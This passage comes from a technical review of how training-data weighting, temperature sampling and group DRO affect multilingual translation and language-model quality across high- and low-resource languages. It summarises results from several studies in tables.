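If α is 0.3, an illustrative value, and the share equals p, cutting one pair's weight from 90 to 50 percent raises its reducible loss by 19 percent, while raising the other's from 10 to 50 percent lowers its reducible loss by 38 percent. A model 1.8 times as large would return the first pair's loss to its old level. A larger model doesn't remove the percentage increase caused by the lower weight, but the absolute increase is smaller because the reducible loss is lower.

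Languages with small training weights do better than this rule suggests. With 5 percent of the weight, German did as well as it would have in a model of its own with more than 15 percent as many parameters. For translation into English, a language pair with 5 percent of the weight did as well as it would have in its own model with more than 30 percent as many. Shifting a little training weight from a dominant language to a neglected one can therefore help the neglected one a lot.

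Fernandes and colleagues found no significant difference between pairing German with French and pairing it with Chinese. They left low-resource languages for later work. A model trained on hundreds of millions of sentences hardly overfits, so giving a language pair more weight always helps that pair.

### When more training hurts both languages

In *On the Pareto Front of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) included languages with little data. They trained over 200 models, varying each language's share of the training from 10 to 90 percent. When English–French and English–Chinese each had 10 million sentence pairs, a gain in one meant a loss in the other. When they cut Chinese to 260,000 pairs, its results improved as its share rose from 10 to 20 percent. Raising its share further made Chinese gradually worse and also hurt French.

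The researchers call this the "collapse" of the Pareto front. The front still exists, but models trained with too much weight on the small language, such as model T, fall inside it.

They fitted a formula for the loss on a language with share p and D million sentence pairs:

(0.07p)^(−0.20) + (D^(−0.33) − 0.50) × (1.18p)^(1.21) + M

M is a constant for each language. The first term falls as the share grows, because the model devotes more capacity to the language. The second term represents overfitting. It is almost zero with 10 million pairs, so more training keeps helping. With 260,000 pairs, the loss given by the formula is lowest at a share of about 35 percent.

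In an experiment with four languages, helping the small ones hurt the large ones more as τ rose. The table gives BLEU for translation out of English, averaged over three seeds.

| Sampling | French, 10 million pairs | German, 4.6 million | Chinese, 260,000 | Hindi, 260,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 28.3 | 28.2 | 15.7 | 6.4 |
| τ = 2 | 27.7 | 28.1 | 20.5 | 10.9 |
| τ = 5 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 21.1 | 10.8 |
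| τ = 10 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 21.8 | 11.4 |
| τ = 100 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| Shares from the formula | 27.3 | 28.0 | 20.9 | 11.3 |

When τ rose from 1 to 2, French lost 0.6 points and German lost 0.1, while Chinese and Hindi each gained more than 4. When τ rose from 10 to 100, Chinese gained 0.3 points and the other three languages each lost about that much or more.

With only German and Hindi, τ = 5 gives Hindi 36 percent of the training, close to the formula's best share, and τ = 100 gives it 49 percent. The larger share raised the loss in both languages, from 1.55 to 1.68 in German and from 2.51 to 2.69 in Hindi, so even a developer who cared only about Hindi would have had reason to leave most of the training to German. Chen and colleagues also used the formula to find the best share for Hindi alone, ignoring German. With that share, Hindi scored 12.6 and German 34.4, both better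 than at τ = 5. Compared with proportional sampling, Hindi gained 4.2 points and German lost 2.2.

Part of the harm to small languages may come from the choice of checkpoint. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest average validation loss, but by that point in training the loss on a small language may already have passed its minimum.

They also conclude that larger models overfit small languages more. They refitted the two exponents for models of three sizes and kept the rest of the formula. The overfitting exponent rose from 1.21 at 64 million parameters to 3.43 at 317 million. By this formula, a larger model could tolerate more oversampling up to a point. The best share for a language with 260,000 pairs would rise from about 35 to just over 50 percent, but the loss would climb more steeply beyond it. The comparison mixes size with training length, because the largest model trained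 for four times as many steps on batches four times as large.

### When larger models remove interference

A language in a shared model can lose compared with a different mixture, or compared with having a model of its own. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, measured the second kind of loss as

(loss of a separate model − loss of the multilingual model) / loss of the separate model

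A negative value means interference. They used models with 11, 44, 176 and 704 million parameters.

In one experiment, English–Spanish had 15.2 million sentence pairs, a fifth of the total. Interference was severe in the two smallest models and absent at 176 million parameters. At 704 million, Spanish did clearly better than in a separate model. Translation into English showed interference only in the smallest model. The number of other languages and their similarity to Spanish mattered little unless Spanish had very little data.

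The researchers then trained on 15 languages and varied τ. These are BLEU scores for translation from English into four of them. Czech had the most data, with 52 million pairs, and Gujarati had the least, with 156,000. French had the highest BLEU scores and Kazakh the lowest, though scores in different target languages are not strictly comparable.

| Parameters | Training | Czech | French | Gujarati | Kazakh |
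|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | Separate models | 19.6 | 35.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| | Joint, τ = 1 | 16.7 | 31.9 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| | Joint, τ = 2 | 15.5 | 30.8 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| | Joint, τ = 5 | 14.5 | 29.9 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| 176 million | Separate models | 23.1 | 40.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| | Joint, τ = 1 | 22.4 | 39.6 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| | Joint, τ = 2 | 22.1 | 39.3 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| | Joint, τ = 5 | 21.1 | 37.7 | 12.3 | 5.2 |
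| 704 million | Separate models | 22.9 | 40.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| | Joint, τ = 1 | 23.4 | 40.7 | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| | Joint, τ = 2 | 23.0 | 40.4 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| | Joint, τ = 5 | 21.9 | 38.9 | 13.0 | 3.8 |

In the smallest model, every gain came with losses in the well-served languages. At τ = 5, French scored 5.2 points lower than with a separate model, while Gujarati scored 7.6 points higher. At 176 million parameters, raising τ from 2 to 5 worsened results in all four languages. At 704 million, the joint model with τ = 2 beat the separate models in all 15 languages. French still scored 0.3 points lower than at τ = 1, so rebalancing slightly reduced its score even at this size.

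However, more parameters did not raise the lowest score. Kazakh's best score was 6.3 at 176 million parameters and 4.7 at 704 million, although the average over all 15 languages at τ = 2 rose from 21.6 to 22.1. Overfitting is a likely reason for Kazakh's lower score. A developer who enlarges a model to protect its French performance may therefore also have to limit how often training repeats the small corpora.

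Shaham and colleagues argue that complex methods for reducing interference may be unnecessary, because a larger model and a tuned τ remove most of it. An image experiment by Michel and colleagues gives this some support. They treated 20 groups of image categories as tasks for a small network, and found that the differences between Lookahead-DRO, group DRO and equal weighting shrank as the network grew. They conclude that their method, Lookahead-DRO, is mainly useful when capacity is scarce. Neither study tested whether worst-group training still helps when a language scores low because it has too little text.

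### What later work changed

The translation studies used few languages or fairly small models, and Longpre and colleagues note that the earlier scaling experiments covered only two or three language pairs. They confirm that a larger model can cover more languages without a higher loss on any of them, given enough extra data. They also found that some pairs of languages help each other much more than other pairs do, whereas Fernandes and colleagues saw no effect of language similarity. *ShapleyLaw* also estimates how much each language contributes to every other.

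In *PiKE*, Li and colleagues varied how strongly they prioritized high-loss languages when training a billion-parameter model on English, Hindi and German. The strongest of three settings gave the most even perplexities, but the middle setting gave the lowest perplexity and the best scores on downstream tasks. Prioritizing weaker languages therefore improved overall performance only up to a point.

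In Foroutan and colleagues' model with 400 languages, rebalancing barely changed the loss on English but clearly lowered English benchmark scores. The scaling laws predict loss, so a developer who relies on them could underestimate how much worse the model becomes for English speakers.

### The costs of worst-group training side by side

The table compares worst-group methods against τ = 5 for translation, τ = 3.33 for language modelling, and ordinary training for the other tasks. Higher is better for BLEU and F1, and lower is better for perplexity and CER.

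| Experiment | Worst score | Average | A well-served language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, group DRO, BLEU out of English | 10.04 → 10.29 | 20.29 → 19.01 | French, 32.36 → 29.43 |
| Zhou and colleagues, χ-IBR, BLEU out of English | 10.04 → 10.73 | 20.29 → 20.72 | French, 32.36 → 33.16 |
| Michel and colleagues, group DRO, perplexity | 41.2 → 35.1 | 24.0 → 24.5 | – |
| Michel and colleagues, Lookahead-DRO, perplexity | 41.2 → 55.5 | 24.0 → 23.6 | – |
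| Bartelds and colleagues, CTC-DRO, MMS on set 5, CER | 90.0 → 57.5 | 26.0 → 24.3 | German, 5.4 → 10.9 |
| Bartelds and colleagues, CTC-DRO, MMS on 18 languages, CER | 66.1 → 60.2 | 19.9 → 20.5 | – |
| Chalkidis and colleagues, group DRO, macro-F1 | 65.0 → 69.9 | 67.8 → 70.5 | – |

Zhou and colleagues' group DRO model did worse than sampling at τ = 100 in all four languages, so it was not on the Pareto front. χ-IBR improved results in other languages but worsened them in Turkish.

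Even when the average error rate improves, some speakers may be seriously worse off. A German speaker whose transcripts go from 5 to 11 errors per hundred characters could lose more than another speaker gains from a drop from 90 to 57, which still leaves the transcripts unusable.

### DoReMi, which uses group DRO to choose the data

Developers of large language models face a similar problem with sources of text, such as web pages, books and computer code. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, apply group DRO to sources instead of languages. They use it only in a small model, to find a data mixture for a large one:

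1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO. The loss of each source is its excess over the reference model's loss, with negative values for single tokens set to zero.
3. Average the weights of the sources over the whole run and discard the second model.
4. Sample data according to these average weights and train the large model in the ordinary way.

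The reference loss serves as a baseline. Each update also mixes in a small uniform weight so that no source's weight drops to zero.

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the training data mixture for a model with 8 billion. Choosing the mixture took 8 percent of the computation needed to train the larger model. On The Pile, a collection of 22 sources, the new mixture raised average accuracy on five tasks by 6.5 percentage points, and the model matched the accuracy it reached with the default mixture in 2.6 times fewer steps. The highest log-perplexity on any source fell from 1.71 to 1.46.

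The model improved on all 22 sources, including those whose share of the training data shrank, so the default mixture was well inside the front. Pile-CC, a varied collection of web pages, rose from 11 to 61 percent of the mixture, while arXiv papers fell from 10.5 to 0.4 percent. The researchers suggest that very predictable text can be learned from few examples, that very unpredictable text also needs little training, and that training on the sources in between improves the model on the others.

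DoReMi helps less when the starting mixture is better chosen. On a second dataset, with eight sources, one round of DoReMi did about as well as uniform weights. A second round, starting from the first round's weights, matched weights that other developers had tuned on the test tasks.

Training directly with group DRO worked less well for larger models. At 280 million parameters, the model trained with group DRO had lower perplexity than an ordinary one on 19 of 22 sources. At 1 billion, it was worse on all 22. An ordinary billion-parameter model trained on the data mixture group DRO produced still beat one trained on the default mixture on 19 sources. Xie and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in multiplying losses by weights instead of resampling the data. Zhou and colleagues found the same in translation.

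The size of the small model affects the chosen mixture too. With a billion-parameter model in step 2, most of the extra weight went to a different collection of web pages. The 8-billion-parameter model then had a highest log-perplexity of 1.58, which was better than the default's 1.71 but worse than the 1.46 reached when step 2 used a smaller model.

GRAPE later dropped the reference model and instead compared how fast the model improved on each group. Fan and colleagues tested it on English text with models of 125 million and 700 million parameters, using six reasoning benchmarks as the groups. Updating the weights every 100 steps took about 15 percent more gradient computation than ordinary training.

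DoReMi might be harder to apply to languages, because a baseline can hide the disadvantage of having little data. The method also doesn't limit how often data is repeated, and a large model might overfit a small corpus at a weight that was harmless for a small model.

### Countries, difficulty levels and skills as groups

Developers also train language models on people's preferences between two answers. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to this training. The groups in its main experiment were survey respondents from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named a country, and the model learned to prefer that country's most popular answer to another answer picked at random.

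Ramesh and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B with five random seeds. Compared with ordinary preference training, their method lowered the highest loss of any country, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap in loss. In simulations with two groups of equal size but different preferences, it also outperformed weighting by group size, which has no effect when the sizes are equal. They warn that focusing only on the group with the highest loss may be too conservative and lower average performance, so they offer a version that also takes the average loss into account. They expect little benefit when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally difficult.

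In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group reasoning problems by difficulty. They train models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on attempts at these problems. A program sorts the problems by how often at least one of eight recent attempts succeeded, and regroups a problem when this rate changes. One version of the method gives more weight to groups with high average losses. The other makes more attempts where the results vary most, while keeping the average number of attempts the same.

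The share of problems solved within eight attempts rose by 9 to 13 percent with the first version and by 9 to 11 percent with the second, relative to standard training. This design limits how much the best-served group can lose, because a problem the model starts failing moves to a harder group and can regain weight. Grouping by language does not limit losses this way. German text stays in the German group however much the model forgets, and gets more weight only when its loss is high compared with other languages.

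In distillation, a small model learns to imitate larger ones. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on three teachers, with mathematics, programming and instruction following as the groups. Plain group DRO responded badly to noise. The group with the highest loss changed 52 times in 145 steps, and in more than half of the steps without a sudden jump, its loss exceeded the next group's by less than one standard deviation of the noise.

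The programming loss also jumped briefly to about 30 times its usual level, which raised that group's weight from 0.30 to 0.56, where it stayed. In group DRO with step size η, a single loss of M adds ηM to the logarithm of the group's weight relative to the others, and only later differences in loss can offset that increase. Small or noisy batches in a low-resource language could have the same effect.

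The method, which ranked first on most of the six benchmarks, limits the influence of sudden jumps, responds less to differences small enough to be noise, and defines the worst group as the one that has fallen furthest below its own best level. This definition avoids comparing losses between groups and would protect a well-served language from a sharp decline. But a language that the model has always served badly would get no extra weight, because it has not declined.

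### Languages as groups in large models

No published study appears to have tested group DRO with languages as the groups on a language model with several billion parameters. GRAPE, by Fan and colleagues, comes close, with eight target languages as groups, but all eight were left out of the training data, and the English experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters. A 2026 study fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with languages as separate tasks but did not use group DRO.
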